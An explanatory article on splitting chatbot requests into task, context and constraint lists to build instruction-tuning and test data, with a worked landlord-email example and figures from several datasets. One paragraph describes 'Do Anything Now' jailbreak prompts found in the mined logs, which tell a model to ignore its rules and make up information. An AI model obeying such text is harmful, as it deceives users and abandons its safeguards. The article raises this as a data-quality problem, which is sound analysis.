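# Rewriting User Requests into Task, Context and Constraint Lists to Make Instruction-Tuning Data: Methods and Quality Problems

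## What the rewriting produces and what it is used for

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and good answers so that it does what people ask. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, but this alone does not make it an assistant. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found in *Self-Instruct* (2022) that GPT-3 without instruction tuning usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping.

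Instruction tuning takes many examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the published recipe of the open model Olmo 3, uses 2.1 million in the first stage alone. Writing instructions by hand is slow and expensive, so developers take requests that users have typed to a chatbot and have a language model split each one into a task, its context and a list of constraints (conditions the answer must meet). Software can then swap these parts, and a model can turn the new set back into an ordinary instruction, sometimes in another language. The results serve as training examples or test questions.

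### One request in pieces

In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) define task, context and constraint for RealInstruct, their test set of real users' requests that GPT-4 split into these parts. The task is the primary objective the model should achieve. The context is the additional information that helps the model understand the task, including any text it has to work on, such as a paper to be summarised. Constraints are the conditions, limitations or requirements that shape the output, such as its length, format, content or style. Ferraz and colleagues also want each constraint to be actionable, so that a judge can tell whether an answer meets it, and self-contained, so that the judge can understand it without reading the others.

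Take an invented request from a tenant:

> Can you write an email to my landlord? The boiler has been broken for nine days and we have a baby at home. Ask for a repair this week. I reported it on 3, 6 and 10 November, so list those three dates in bullet points. Keep it under 120 words, polite but firm, and don't threaten legal action.

Split up, it gives one task, a context and five constraints.

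| Part | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write an email to the landlord about the broken boiler. | |
| Context | The boiler has been broken for nine days. There is a baby at home. The tenant reported the fault on 3, 6 and 10 November. | |
| Constraint 1 | Ask for a repair this week. | Judgement |
| Constraint 2 | Stay under 120 words. | A program counts the words |
| Constraint 3 | Be polite but firm. | Judgement |
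| Constraint 4 | Do not threaten legal action. | Judgement |
| Constraint 5 | List in bullets the three dates on which the tenant reported the fault. | A program looks for three bullets and the dates |

The word limit and the bulleted dates are hard constraints, which a small program called a checker can test. The other three are soft constraints, which require a reader to judge the email. In practice, the reader is usually another language model, called a judge model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives "write with a funny tone" as an instruction with an unclear standard, and "polite but firm" has the same problem. The ban on legal threats is also hard to check with a program, because a search for "court" and "lawyer" would miss "you will not like what I do next". Checkers can misjudge hard constraints too. Zhou and colleagues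 describe an email that must end with a fixed sentence. If a model writes the sentence in bold, a naive checker fails it because of the asterisks.

The boundaries between the parts are partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues point out that "write an essay about school safety" can be a single instruction, or an instruction to write about a given topic with "school safety" as the input. Similarly, "ask for a repair this week" could go in the tenant's task instead of the constraint list. This matters because only items on the constraint list count towards the score in RealInstruct. The baby is in the context, and the tenant did not ask for the email to mention the baby, so an email that doesn't loses no points.

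### Imitation, preference pairs and rewards

The simplest use of such data is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training a pretrained model on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-word objective as before. For the boiler request, the pair would be the tenant's message and an email that meets all five constraints. The model learns to produce similar emails, but the pair does not mark which features of the email were required. For example, a 95-word email would have been just as good an answer to a request with no word limit.

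A preference pair consists of a better and a worse answer to the same instruction, for instance a 110-word email and a 150-word email that are otherwise much alike. The usual training method, direct preference optimization, uses these pairs without a separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026, an overview for engineers). The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) credits the contrast between better and worse answers with teaching its model the constraints in an instruction, and reports success with length control. The model's developers built those pairs by hand, but a checker can also sort the answers. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) had five models answer the same prompts, then paired a preferred answer that met every constraint with a rejected answer that missed at least one.

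Reinforcement learning doesn't require stored answers. The model writes several answers to an instruction, a program scores each, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a fixed rule gives the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For an instruction with several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues add up the weighted rewards for each constraint. An email with 110 words and no bullets would earn the reward for length but not the one for the dates. Fixed rules cannot measure politeness, so developers who want to reward soft constraints need a judge model or some other learned score.

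*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe with all three stages in this order and reports consistent gains from each. According to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining*, the Olmo 3 dataset for precise instruction following supplies 136,833 of the 2.1 million imitation examples (about 6.5%) and 35,057 of some 150,000 preference pairs (nearly a quarter).

When the same material is used as a test, graders check each response against the constraint list. Many emails to the landlord could be correct, so comparing a response with a single reference answer would reveal little. Five separate yes-or-no questions, one for each constraint, are much easier to answer, and they show which constraints the response missed.

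Developers also want explicit constraints because users set them. Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30% of real requests to language models contain them. They also found that GPT-4, then among the strongest models, missed at least one constraint in more than 21% of the RealInstruct requests. In one case, a user wanted a Twitter post with no hashtags, but four models, including GPT-4-Turbo, wrote posts with hashtags.

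### From Self-Instruct to IFEval

The format grew out of earlier work that did not use constraint lists. Wang and colleagues started Self-Instruct with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write more. GPT-3 then wrote an output for each new instruction, and an input where one was needed. Filters removed near-duplicates and obvious failures, leaving 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output pairs. Training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human labels.

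That is a striking gain from rather poor data. One of the team reviewed 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, and only 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Wang and colleagues argue that even faulty examples are still useful because most are in the right format or partly correct. This is plausible for a model that could not follow instructions at all, but the argument is weaker when the aim is to teach a model to stay under 120 words, because a 140-word answer teaches it to exceed the limit.

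*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made the method cheap. It used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher (the model that writes the examples) and produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. In a blind comparison by five of the team, a small model trained on this data won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89. The small model also reproduced traits of the teacher's output, including short answers. Alpaca kept the three fields of Self-Instruct: instruction, input and output. In that format the tenant's facts could go in the input, but all five constraints would go in the instruction field with the task. A developer would have to read the instruction text to remove the word limit or to count how many examples had one.

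Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), made existing instructions harder by rewriting them. It started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT rewrote every instruction using one of six prompts, picked at random. Five of the prompts deepened the instruction, including one that told the model to add one more constraint or requirement in 10 to 20 extra words. The sixth asked for a new and rarer instruction in the same domain. This produced 250,000 instructions. On the hardest test questions, human annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to ChatGPT's by 42.9% to 35.0%, but over the whole test they preferred ChatGPT's by 40.8% to 28.0%.

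Evol-Instruct let developers add constraints on purpose, but it did not check them. Its four filters removed rewrites that added no information, rewrites that copied phrases from the prompt, short answers containing "sorry", and answers made only of punctuation and filler words. An answer that ignored the new constraint could pass all four, and so could a constraint that made no sense. For example, a rewrite of the boiler request might require the email to give the boiler's serial number, which the tenant never supplied, so the teacher model would have to make one up. The problem persisted with better models. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) still found unreasonable constraints and nonsensical queries among model-evolved instructions.

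IFEval, the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, dealt with the checking by admitting only constraints that a program can check. There are 25 types, among them word counts, required and forbidden words, numbers of bullet points, all lower case, and no commas. The team attached one to three of them at random to a simple request, had a model find illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand. This gave 541 prompts. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of them and met 83.6% of the constraints taken singly. The first figure is a strict score and the second a soft score. (IFEval's own "strict" means that the checker sees the raw answer. Its "loose" version also tries the answer without asterisks or without its first or last line.)

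For a boiler email, a checker like IFEval's can verify the word limit and the bullets, but it would pass an abusive email with three correct dates. IFEval's constraints are also unlike those that people set. Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct belonged to any of IFEval's 25 types, and that 11 of the types never occurred there.

High scores on IFEval have since become common. According to *IFEval Benchmark*, an online overview on systems-analysis.ru, GPT-5 scored 95.9%, but only 78.4% when it had to succeed on all ten versions of a prompt, with changed wording, distracting additions or altered conditions. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new ones, and leading models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it. Researchers still report both benchmarks.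 For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) calls IFEval a key benchmark and uses IFBench as the harder companion.

### The chain of steps and three ways to go wrong

Current methods join these pieces into a chain. Developers select requests that contain constraints, and a model splits each request into task, context and constraints. Software or a model then varies the list, perhaps by changing the required length from 120 words to 80 or the required format from bullets to a table. In recomposition, a model turns the varied list back into one instruction that reads as if a person had written it. Some projects then translate the instruction. A teacher model writes an answer, and checkers or judge models grade it against the list. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TCIA*, built nearly the whole chain, without the translation, at the video-call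 company Zoom. They say that separating the constraints first lets a developer see what an instruction requires, measure how much two instructions differ, and change one condition at a time.

Every rewriting step can damage the constraints in three basic ways. The first is that a constraint gets lost. One user in RealInstruct asked for things to do in Hawaii "such as hiking, surfing, and must try restaurants". The published split includes hikes, restaurants and "other activities suitable for a couple", but not surfing. In the boiler request, the ban on legal threats is easy to drop because an email without it still looks complete.

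The harm from losing a constraint depends on which step loses it. If the split loses the tenant's ban on mentioning the small claims court and every later step works from the list, the instruction, answer and grade are still consistent. The example is sound, although it no longer matches what the tenant asked for. If the ban is on the list but recomposition drops it, an email that mentions the court will fail for breaking a rule that was not in its instruction. This is unfair to the model in a test, and worse in reinforcement learning because the reward then favours guessing at conditions nobody stated.

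The model can also invent constraints. Another user in RealInstruct wanted a content strategy for a company that makes "professional corporate headshots for remote teams". The list of constraints includes "The headshots are for remote teams", which is a fact about the company and belongs in the context. The model could make the same mistake with the tenant's baby. If it listed "mention the baby" as a constraint, a good email that left the baby out would fail.

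Distorted constraints are harder to spot because the list stays the same length and every item still looks familiar. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request for a travel advertisement that should "focus on" the activities and scenery of the Adirondack mountains. Their split turns this into "must include activities and scenery", so an advertisement with one line about hiking and ten about the hotel would pass. Similarly, "under 120 words" can become "about 120 words", which a 125-word email would satisfy even though it exceeds the tenant's limit.

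## Selecting requests and splitting them

Developers who want real requests take them from logs of people's conversations with chatbots. The companies behind the big chatbots keep most of their logs private, so published work relies on a few public ones, mainly ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

Ferraz and colleagues took the requests for RealInstruct from ShareGPT, a service where ChatGPT users published their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, collected on two free websites, a demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from different models. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used this log for a test set much like RealInstruct but far larger. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used it to collect constraints for a test of long conversations. WildChat holds another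 million conversations, all with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for letting researchers keep the text.

Each log over-represents certain users. People share conversations on ShareGPT because they find them clever, funny or useful, so someone who asked for help with a broken boiler has little reason to share theirs. Chatbot Arena attracts people who like to test models. One request in WildIFEval, for instance, sets up a rap battle between Vicuna and GPT-4. Lior and colleagues warn that their data reflects the interests of the platform's users and may not represent the general population. WildChat probably has a disproportionate number of users who did not want to pay for ChatGPT.

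Some entries are not really requests. For example, WildIFEval includes a prompt for software that answers questions about PDF files, but the slot for the question still contains the word "question" in curly brackets. GPT-4o extracted eight constraints from this prompt, including ones on citations and brevity, even though it contains no question to answer.

### What the filters remove

Almost every project then keeps only the first message of each conversation and drops messages that are not in English, involve programming or contain toxic text. These filters make the data easier to handle, but each also removes a group of users.

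The first-message filter drops the constraints of users who refine their requests as they go. In an example conversation from Canaverde and colleagues, the user opens with "Hello!", then asks for a formal 300-word email to a boss who schedules too many meetings. The user asks for suggestions in a bulleted list in the third message and a more polite tone in the fourth. The filter would keep "Hello!" and discard every constraint. Similarly, if the tenant had asked for an email and typed "under 120 words" only after seeing a long draft, the filter would have removed that limit before the splitting began. The requests that remain complete come from people who put all their conditions in one message, a habit of experienced users.

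The English filter excludes most of the world's users. When developers translate the data into, say, Hindi or German, the training set still contains requests from people who write to chatbots in English.

The code filter removes programmers' requests, and with them many constraints that a program could check, such as exact file formats. It can also remove requests unrelated to code, because the filter prompt for RealInstruct includes all the user's messages in a conversation. If a tenant asked for the boiler email and later for help with a script, the filter could remove both requests.

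Lior and colleagues filter for toxicity with a trained classifier. Canaverde and colleagues use a cruder filter, which deletes any constraint that contains a word from a public list of bad words, or one of the letter sequences "sex", "porn" and "nud". Matching letter sequences would also delete harmless constraints such as "write for readers in Essex" and "give the reader a gentle nudge".

RealInstruct's reviewers also rejected requests that contained personal information or that made no sense without an earlier message or a web page. Both rules are sensible, and Ferraz and colleagues needed the first for privacy. But the privacy rule can exclude requests about letters, complaints and job applications, which are full of names and addresses. The tenant's message passes only because it never names the landlord.

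### Finding requests with constraints

Many of the requests left after these filters still contain no constraints, so Ferraz and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small open model, judge whether each request contained one. Their prompt lists typical signs of a constraint, such as "make sure to follow this" and "avoid mentioning", and gives five examples with yes or no answers. The example answers are debatable. A request for an app idea with "a fun twist" is marked yes, while a request to make money from 100 dollars "as quick as possible with good returns" is marked no.

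Mistral marked 44% of the English requests without code as containing constraints. Human auditors then checked a subset and found constraints in 30% of it. Ferraz and colleagues use 30% as their estimate for real requests in general. However, their guidelines for the auditors describe the subset as requests that Mistral had already marked. If that is right, 30% of the marked requests actually contained constraints, and the estimate for all English requests without code falls to about 13% (30% of 44%), plus any that Mistral missed.

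The filter looks poor on either reading of the 30% figure. If 30% of all the requests contain constraints, at least about 32% of Mistral's yes answers (14 of every 44) were wrong. If the auditors saw only flagged requests, 70% were wrong. A developer who skips the human check will therefore send many requests without constraints to the splitting step, where the model may invent constraints because it has to list some.

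Lior and colleagues reused the prompt with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and kept only the 10% of requests with the highest probability of a "yes" answer. They also dropped requests with more than eight constraints and thinned out 15 stock constraints that each appeared in more than 40 requests. The current version of WildIFEval has 7,523 requests and 24,731 different constraints, with an average of 3.25 per request.

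This stricter cutoff should reduce false positives, but it favours requests whose constraints are clearly marked. A message with a list of rules under the heading "Requirements" will score higher than the tenant's, which mixes its conditions with a story about a boiler and a baby. The average of 3.25 therefore describes the requests that a classifier scored highest, and is a poor guide to how many conditions people usually set.

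Ferraz and colleagues sorted the 1,055 constraints in the RealInstruct test set by hand. The largest named group, at 26.4%, contains constraints that require the model to include something specific. Tone and writing style make up 5.9%, bans 5.3%, and word counts 2.7%, while 28.8% fitted no group. Constraints on content are also the most frequent in WildIFEval. The tenant's "ask for a repair this week" is therefore typical, while the 120-word limit is rather unusual, though much easier to check.

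### Placeholders and jailbreaks

LMSYS-Chat-1M replaces people's names with placeholders such as NAME_1, and these carry over into the examples. In one WildIFEval example, the user wants a story in which the lifeguards of the television series *Baywatch* enter bodybuilding contests, and asks which division would suit each lifeguard's physique. The lifeguards are now called NAME_1 to NAME_6, so the question can't be answered, but the constraint list still requires an answer.

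The software that inserted the placeholders also replaced ordinary words. One request for a literature review includes "NAME_1 your statements as concise and academic as possible", where the user presumably wrote "Make" or "Keep". In a restaurant guide to Hanoi, a placeholder replaced the name of a noodle dish. A list of allowed emotion labels in another request now reads "Anger, NAME_1, Sadness, Fear", probably because "Joy" is also a first name. A model trained on such material could learn to write "Dear NAME_1" to a landlord. Developers can replace the placeholders with invented names, but this would put a name such as "Sarah" in the list of emotions, so someone has to check the cases where the original word didn't refer to a person.

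ShareGPT data also contains stray text. For example, a RealInstruct request about a holiday in Hawaii ends with "Share Prompt", which looks like a button label from a web page.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, are a more serious problem. Lior and colleagues found that some of the requests with the most constraints were jailbreak attempts, including a version of the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which tells the model to play an AI without rules. Under the resulting constraint list, the model must not say that it cannot do something and must make up information instead. A toxicity filter misses this because the wording is polite. Using the list as a test item gives points for fabrication, and training on it would reward the model for obeying. A filter that looks for many explicit constraints is also likely to select such prompts, because they consist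 almost entirely of rules.

### The splitting prompt

To split each request, Ferraz and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short instruction and five worked examples. They told the model to separate the task, context and constraints, to leave the context empty if there was none, and to write nothing else. The output has three fixed headings, with the constraints in a numbered list, and a small program splits the text at the headings.

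Models tend to copy the flaws in worked examples, and these examples have several. One user asks for a "150-word paragraph", but the example answer changes this to "around 150 words". Another says it would be cool if a rap had a catchy chorus, which becomes "the song may have a very catchy chorus". No response can violate that constraint, because "may" makes the chorus optional. A third user describes eating stinky tofu in Taiwan. These details are context by Ferraz and colleagues' definition, but the example lists them as constraints and leaves the context empty.

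The worked example splits a request for a blog post answering 11 questions about toasters into eight constraints, merging related questions such as how long a toaster lasts and how often to replace it. The same request appears with ten constraints among the 14 samples that Ferraz and colleagues print from RealInstruct. An answer that ignores only the question about replacement would break one constraint in either version, but its soft score would be 88% with eight constraints and 90% with ten.

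Lior and colleagues used this prompt, including all five examples, with GPT-4o. This cost about $130, or less than two cents per request, which explains why developers rarely pay people to do it. But because RealInstruct and WildIFEval tend to split requests in the same ways, their similar findings about what users want are weaker evidence than they seem.

They also ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness in its choice of words, so a second run could produce a different list for the same request. The published lists show how much the division can vary. Several evidently come from one template that asks for facts about a region's climate in two-word answers. One of these lists puts all the facts into a single constraint and has three items in total, while another gives each fact its own constraint and has seven. An otherwise perfect answer that omits the rainfall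 scores 67% on the short list and 86% on the long one.

### Two fields or three

Ferraz and colleagues tried a simpler prompt that asked only for a task and a list of constraints, but found that GPT-4 split requests more reliably when it also had a separate field for context. They give no figures for this. They joined the context back to the task straight after the split, so they used the separate field only for splitting.

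The likely reason is that two fields leave the model no suitable place for background facts. It has to put the tenant's nine days without a boiler and the baby in the task, which makes it long, or in the constraint list, where they become false requirements. A third field, for context, lets the model place these facts correctly, though it doesn't always do so, as the company with headshots "for remote teams" showed.

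Keeping three fields also helps developers who want to reuse the pieces. If software replaces the tenant's constraints with new ones, as in TCIA, the facts about the boiler must stay the same, which is much easier when those facts are in a separate field.

The task field is needed because an answer can meet every listed constraint without doing the task. In *IFDECORATOR*, a method for training models with rewards, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for a blog post title wrapped in double angle brackets. A checker that looks only for the brackets would accept the bare word "title" between them, so they check separately whether the answer fulfils the user's intent. Ferraz and colleagues address the same problem by telling their judge model to count a constraint as broken if the answer fails to perform the main task.

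### Splitting a whole conversation

Canaverde and colleagues avoid the first-message filter by giving the model all the user's messages in a conversation at once. The prompt defines a task as a directive that specifies an action or goal, and a constraint as a restriction on the form, style or structure of the answer. The model may reason before it returns a structured record for each message, containing the message number, the task, and the constraints and their types. If a message contains no task, as with "Hello!", the task field is an empty string and the constraint field is an empty list, so a program can distinguish "no constraints" from a missing reply.

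They allow four types of constraint: language, style, format and numbers. They left out constraints on content because these were harder to extract and rarely make sense with a different task. In the example about the boss, the email's request for more understanding about meetings is part of the task. Including suggestions for better meetings is also a task, and only the bulleted list counts as a constraint. RealInstruct would probably have listed both requests as constraints.

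Splitting a conversation message by message can produce constraints that depend on earlier messages. For example, if the user's last message becomes "write in a more polite tone", nobody can judge whether a response meets this constraint without the earlier draft. A developer who wants to reuse it has to rewrite it as "write in a polite tone", which is a weaker demand if the draft was already polite.

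Canaverde and colleagues then filter the extracted constraints with three judge models, using 100 tasks for each test. A constraint must suit at least 70% of the tasks. At least 70% of answers written without the constraint must violate it, which removes conditions that answers often meet anyway, such as "answer in proper English". The judges must also agree in at least 70% of cases on whether an answer meets the constraint. Only 1,446 constraints passed all three tests.

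Most of the tenant's list would fail. The request for a repair this week and the ban on legal threats would fail because they are about content. "Polite but firm" might fail because models are polite anyway or because judges disagree about firmness. The word limit would survive, and perhaps the bullets, but without the dates. Dropping the rest is reasonable for SEQUOR, which attaches its constraints to new questions from invented users, but it would be a bad way to record what this tenant wanted.

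### How reviewers check a split

Ferraz and colleagues did not trust GPT-4's output for their test set. They reviewed 302 splits themselves, after practising on 15 that everyone had annotated. Their guidelines ask reviewers to look for the following problems:

- The list misses a relevant constraint.
- The list contains something the user never asked for.
- Two constraints repeat each other.
- A reader cannot understand a constraint without reading the others.
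- One item bundles unrelated conditions, so that an answer can meet half of it.
- The wording is too vague for a judge to apply.

Reviewers could change a split only if a fault in it would affect the grading of answers. Even so, they corrected or rewrote 128 of the 302 splits (42.4%). Ferraz and colleagues do not break this figure down by type of error, so it is unclear how many constraints GPT-4 left out and how many it invented.

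The reviewed test set has about 3.5 constraints per request, compared with about 3.0 for the 842 requests that nobody reviewed. This may be because reviewers mostly added missing constraints and separated bundled ones, or the test requests may have been longer to begin with.

Review doesn't catch everything either, as the missing surfing and the headshots for remote teams show. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, also omits several explicit conditions from its lists in the examples that Lior and colleagues print from WildIFEval. One user wants the first three sentences of each restaurant description, but the list mentions only the format and the ban on paraphrasing. Another wants a photo description of more than 150 words, but the list leaves out the length requirement. A third wants a story that covers only the first hour after waking up, but the list includes only dialogue and detail. The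 tested model in WildIFEval still sees the full request, so these omissions make the test too lenient, and a story about the whole day could get full marks.

### Recall and precision

Two standard measures, recall and precision, describe the quality of a constraint list more exactly than a count of faulty splits does. Recall is the share of the user's constraints that appear correctly on the list, and precision is the share of items on the list that are correct. Both require a reference list, which a person normally writes.

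Suppose a model splits the tenant's request like this:

| What the tenant asked for | What the model listed |
|---|---|
| Ask for a repair this week | Ask for a repair this week |
| Stay under 120 words | Stay under 120 words |
| Be polite but firm | Be polite but firm |
| List the three dates in bullets | List the three dates in bullets |
| Do not threaten legal action | (missing) |
| (not requested) | Mention the baby |

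The tenant set five constraints and the model found four, so recall is 4/5 = 80%. Four of the five items the model listed are correct, so precision is also 4/5 = 80%. Comparing only the number of constraints would reveal no error, because both lists have five.

A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. If it lists only the word limit and the bullets, its precision is 100% but its recall is 40%. A model that lists all five constraints but also adds the nine days, the baby and the landlord as requirements has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5/8, or about 63%. A distorted constraint lowers both measures. If the model in the table had also written "about 120 words", only three items would be correct and both measures would fall to 60%.

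Whether recall or precision matters more depends on how the lists are used. In a test that shows models the original request, bad answers can pass if the list misses some of the user's constraints (low recall), and good answers can fail if it includes constraints the user never set (low precision). Low precision is especially harmful under strict scoring, because one invented constraint is enough to fail a perfect email.

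Lists also go wrong more often than single constraints do. If a model handles each constraint correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five of the tenant's constraints right in only 59% of attempts (0.9⁵). GPT-4 produced acceptable lists for 57.6% of requests with an average of 3.5 constraints, which by the same calculation corresponds to about 85% accuracy per constraint. This is a rough estimate, since errors in one list are probably related and some corrections concerned wording.

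### Where the task ends

Calculating recall and precision requires an agreed reference list, but people often disagree about what belongs on it. Annotators can understand the tenant perfectly and still produce different lists. If one puts "ask for a repair this week" in the task, the list has four constraints instead of five. Another might list six, separating the request for a repair from the deadline, because an email that says "please fix this soon" asks for the repair but leaves out the deadline.

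RealInstruct is inconsistent in how it splits similar requests. For a user who wants a content strategy "focused on the ideal customer profile", it lists the focus as a constraint. For another who wants a summary of a research proposal "focusing on the role of the Marketing Manager", it leaves the focus in the task, so only the first user's focus counts towards the score.

Lior and colleagues acknowledge that the line between task and constraint is vague and that some of their constraints mostly repeat the task. For example, one user asks which ethical and legal frameworks could justify hiding a patient's medicine in apple sauce, and the first constraint is to identify such frameworks. Almost any relevant answer satisfies that constraint, so including it raises soft scores without testing whether the model follows conditions.

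A practical way to tell a constraint from part of the task is to remove the phrase and see whether the job stays the same. The tenant still needs an email about a boiler if "this week" is removed, so the deadline is a constraint. Removing "about the broken boiler" would leave an email that could be about anything, so the boiler belongs in the task.

Ferraz and colleagues allow reviewers to state the same information in both the task and the constraint list. This works well in a test, because the condition counts and the task still reads naturally, but it is risky when developers vary the constraints to make new instructions. If the task includes "this week" and software changes the constraint to "within a month", the new instruction contradicts itself. When the constraints will be varied, each condition should appear only in the constraint list.

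### What bad splitting cost Mistral 7B

A 2024 experiment by Ferraz and colleagues gives some idea of how much splitting errors matter. It used their procedure DeCRIM, short for "decompose, critique and refine". A model answers the request, a splitter lists the constraints, and a critic checks the answer against each one. If the answer breaks any, the model gets a list of the broken constraints and revises the answer, for up to ten rounds.

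Mistral 7B wrote the answers. The constraint list came either from Mistral or from each test's human-verified lists. The critic was either Mistral or a copy of it trained on about 2,500 judgements by GPT-4-Turbo. For comparison, Mistral also answered once, with a reminder to follow all the constraints. The scores are the percentage of requests for which the answer met every constraint.

| Constraint list | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
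|---|---|---|---|
| None (reminder only) | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral's own | Mistral itself | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Human-verified | Mistral itself | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Mistral's own | Trained critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| Human-verified | Trained critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Human-verified | The test's own grader | 93.7 | 80.4 |

With the trained critic and Mistral's own lists, the relative gains over the reminder were 4.8% on RealInstruct and 1.2% on IFEval. With human-verified lists, they were 7.3% and 8.0%. Replacing Mistral's lists with the human-verified ones raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points on RealInstruct (about six more of the 302 requests) and 4.1 points on IFEval (about 22 more of the 541).

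Verified lists also helped when Mistral was its own critic, which makes sense because a critic can't flag a violation of a constraint that isn't on its list. If Mistral leaves the tenant's ban on legal threats off the list, the threat stays in the email through all ten rounds. But the critic matters more. Replacing the trained critic with the test's own grader added another 11.3 points on RealInstruct and 15.5 on IFEval. With Vicuna 7B, a weaker answering model, verified lists and the trained critic slightly lowered the RealInstruct score, from 57.6 to 57.0.

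The gain from verified lists is best treated as an upper estimate, for two reasons. The graders scored the answers against the same lists that Mistral had been given, so it was working from the grading criteria. Ferraz and colleagues also report the best round for each set-up, which favours the set-up whose scores vary most between rounds. However, the trained critic had learned from the 842 requests whose splits nobody had reviewed, so splitting errors may have reduced the scores in a way the comparison cannot show.

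Mistral 7B is weak by today's standards, and a current model would find more of the constraints on its own. Ferraz and colleagues already called this step relatively straightforward and suggested leaving it to a dedicated model. That is hard to reconcile with their own review, in which GPT-4, a far stronger model than Mistral 7B, needed correction on more than 40% of requests.

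## Adding and exchanging constraints

The tenant's message gives a developer one training example. After splitting it into task, context and constraints, the developer can produce another instruction about the same boiler with each change to the constraint list. The developer mainly has to choose where to get the new constraints. TCIA takes them from other requests, UltraIF (2025) trains a model to supply them, and RECAST (2025) extracts them from finished answers.

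### Borrowing from similar requests

Ma and colleagues built TCIA's set of constraints from Tulu 3, an open collection of training examples that covers maths, code, writing and general chat. A model split each instruction into a task type, a task and constraints, and clustering similar task types reduced these types to 9,728. Maths and code dominate, while text and document generation, probably the closest match for an email to a landlord, accounts for only 6,153 requests.

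Errors from the splitting step end up in the database. One constraint for probability problems is "The context involves random selection of voters regarding mayor approval", which is a fact from a single exercise. Another requires a value "from previous calculation". Neither makes sense when moved to a different problem.

To vary a request, TCIA uses a breadth-first search, which makes all the one-change variants of the original list before changing any of them again. For each list, it finds the most similar task type in the database. It then adds a random constraint from that type, removes a random constraint from the list, and replaces a random constraint with its closest match in the database, repeating each operation ten times. TCIA measures similarity with an embedding model, which represents related texts as similar lists of numbers.

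Suppose the database has a task type for emails, with the constraints "include a subject line", "keep the message under 80 words" and "use a formal tone". One round on the tenant's list could include these changes:

| Operation | Change to the tenant's list | Length of the new list |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Include a subject line" joins the list | Six constraints |
| Remove | The ban on legal threats disappears | Four constraints |
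| Replace | "Stay under 120 words" becomes "keep the message under 80 words" | Five constraints |

Each new list goes into a queue. In the next round, the software might take the list with the subject line and remove the bulleted dates. In every round, the task remains an email to the landlord about the broken boiler.

A list of five constraints allows only five different removals, and only five different replacements because the software always picks the closest match. Ten attempts at each operation therefore give fewer than thirty different lists, and most of the variety comes from adding. Ma and colleagues stopped the search at 2,700 lists and drew 2,000 of them at random. One or two changes can yield at most 930 lists (30 + 900), so most of the 2,700 were three changes away from the original.

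A model then turns each list back into prose, and TCIA checks for missing constraints. Another model call scores each instruction for validity and consistency, and TCIA discards those with low scores. It attaches the text to work on, such as a meeting transcript, only after this filtering, so the search chooses constraints without access to that text.

### What the variation achieved

Ma and colleagues compared TCIA with WizardLM's repeated rewriting method on four tasks from their company's meeting software. They measured diversity as one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two instructions, which is 0 for identical texts and higher for less related ones. After one step, average diversity was about 0.85 for TCIA and 0.79 for WizardLM. After three steps, TCIA was still at 0.80, while WizardLM fell below 0.65 on two of the tasks.

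A set of completely unrelated instructions would score even higher on diversity, so Ma and colleagues also report the on-task ratio, the share of instructions that still fit the original task. TCIA's ratio stayed close to 100% for all three steps. WizardLM's started at around 80% and fell below 60%, with a low of 40% on one task.

The gap is probably real, because TCIA never rewrites the task. But the near-perfect figure looks too high, and Ma and colleagues do not explain how they judged whether an instruction was on task. One constraint they praise as precise requires two quotations "from the interviewee" in a summary of a meeting, but most meetings have no interviewee. Another requires a focus on data engineering and analyst roles, which suits very few meetings.

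They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 10,000 examples per task plus Tulu 3 data. For comparison, they trained one copy on WizardLM's instructions and another on a single fixed instruction per task. They also tested all three on one task with constraints that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each constraint.

| New constraint | Fixed instruction | WizardLM | TCIA |
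|---|---|---|---|
| Use a numbered list | 0.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Use no more than five bullet points | 29.4 | 61.2 | 87.6 |
| Sort the output into groups by entity | 42.6 | 64.9 | 82.7 |

The zero for numbered lists shows why variation matters. If the instruction is always the same during training, a model can produce the right kind of answer without using it, so the model need not learn to follow it. Almost any variation fixes this for numbered lists, but TCIA has a clear advantage on the other two constraints.

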